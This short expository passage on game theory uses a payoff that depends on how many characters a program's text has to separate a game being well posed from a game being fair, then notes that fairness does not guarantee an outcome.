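A game can be well posed and unfair. Suppose a single player submits a program, and a computer pays $10 if the program's text has an even number of characters and $1 if it has an odd number. If a strategy is the program's text, every strategy has exactly one payoff, so the game is well posed. It's unfair because adding a space changes the payoff without changing what the program does. The game still has a best strategy, which is to submit any text with an even number of characters.

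If the strategies in the same game are decision rules instead of texts, the description no longer determines a result, because each rule has some wordings of even length and some of odd length and so leads to both $10 and $1. A game that is well posed with texts as strategies is fair to a player exactly when every profile still has a single outcome after decision rules replace that player's texts.

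Fairness doesn't guarantee an outcome either. If one player matches the other's action and the other does the opposite of the first's, both respond only to actions, but no pair of actions satisfies both rules.
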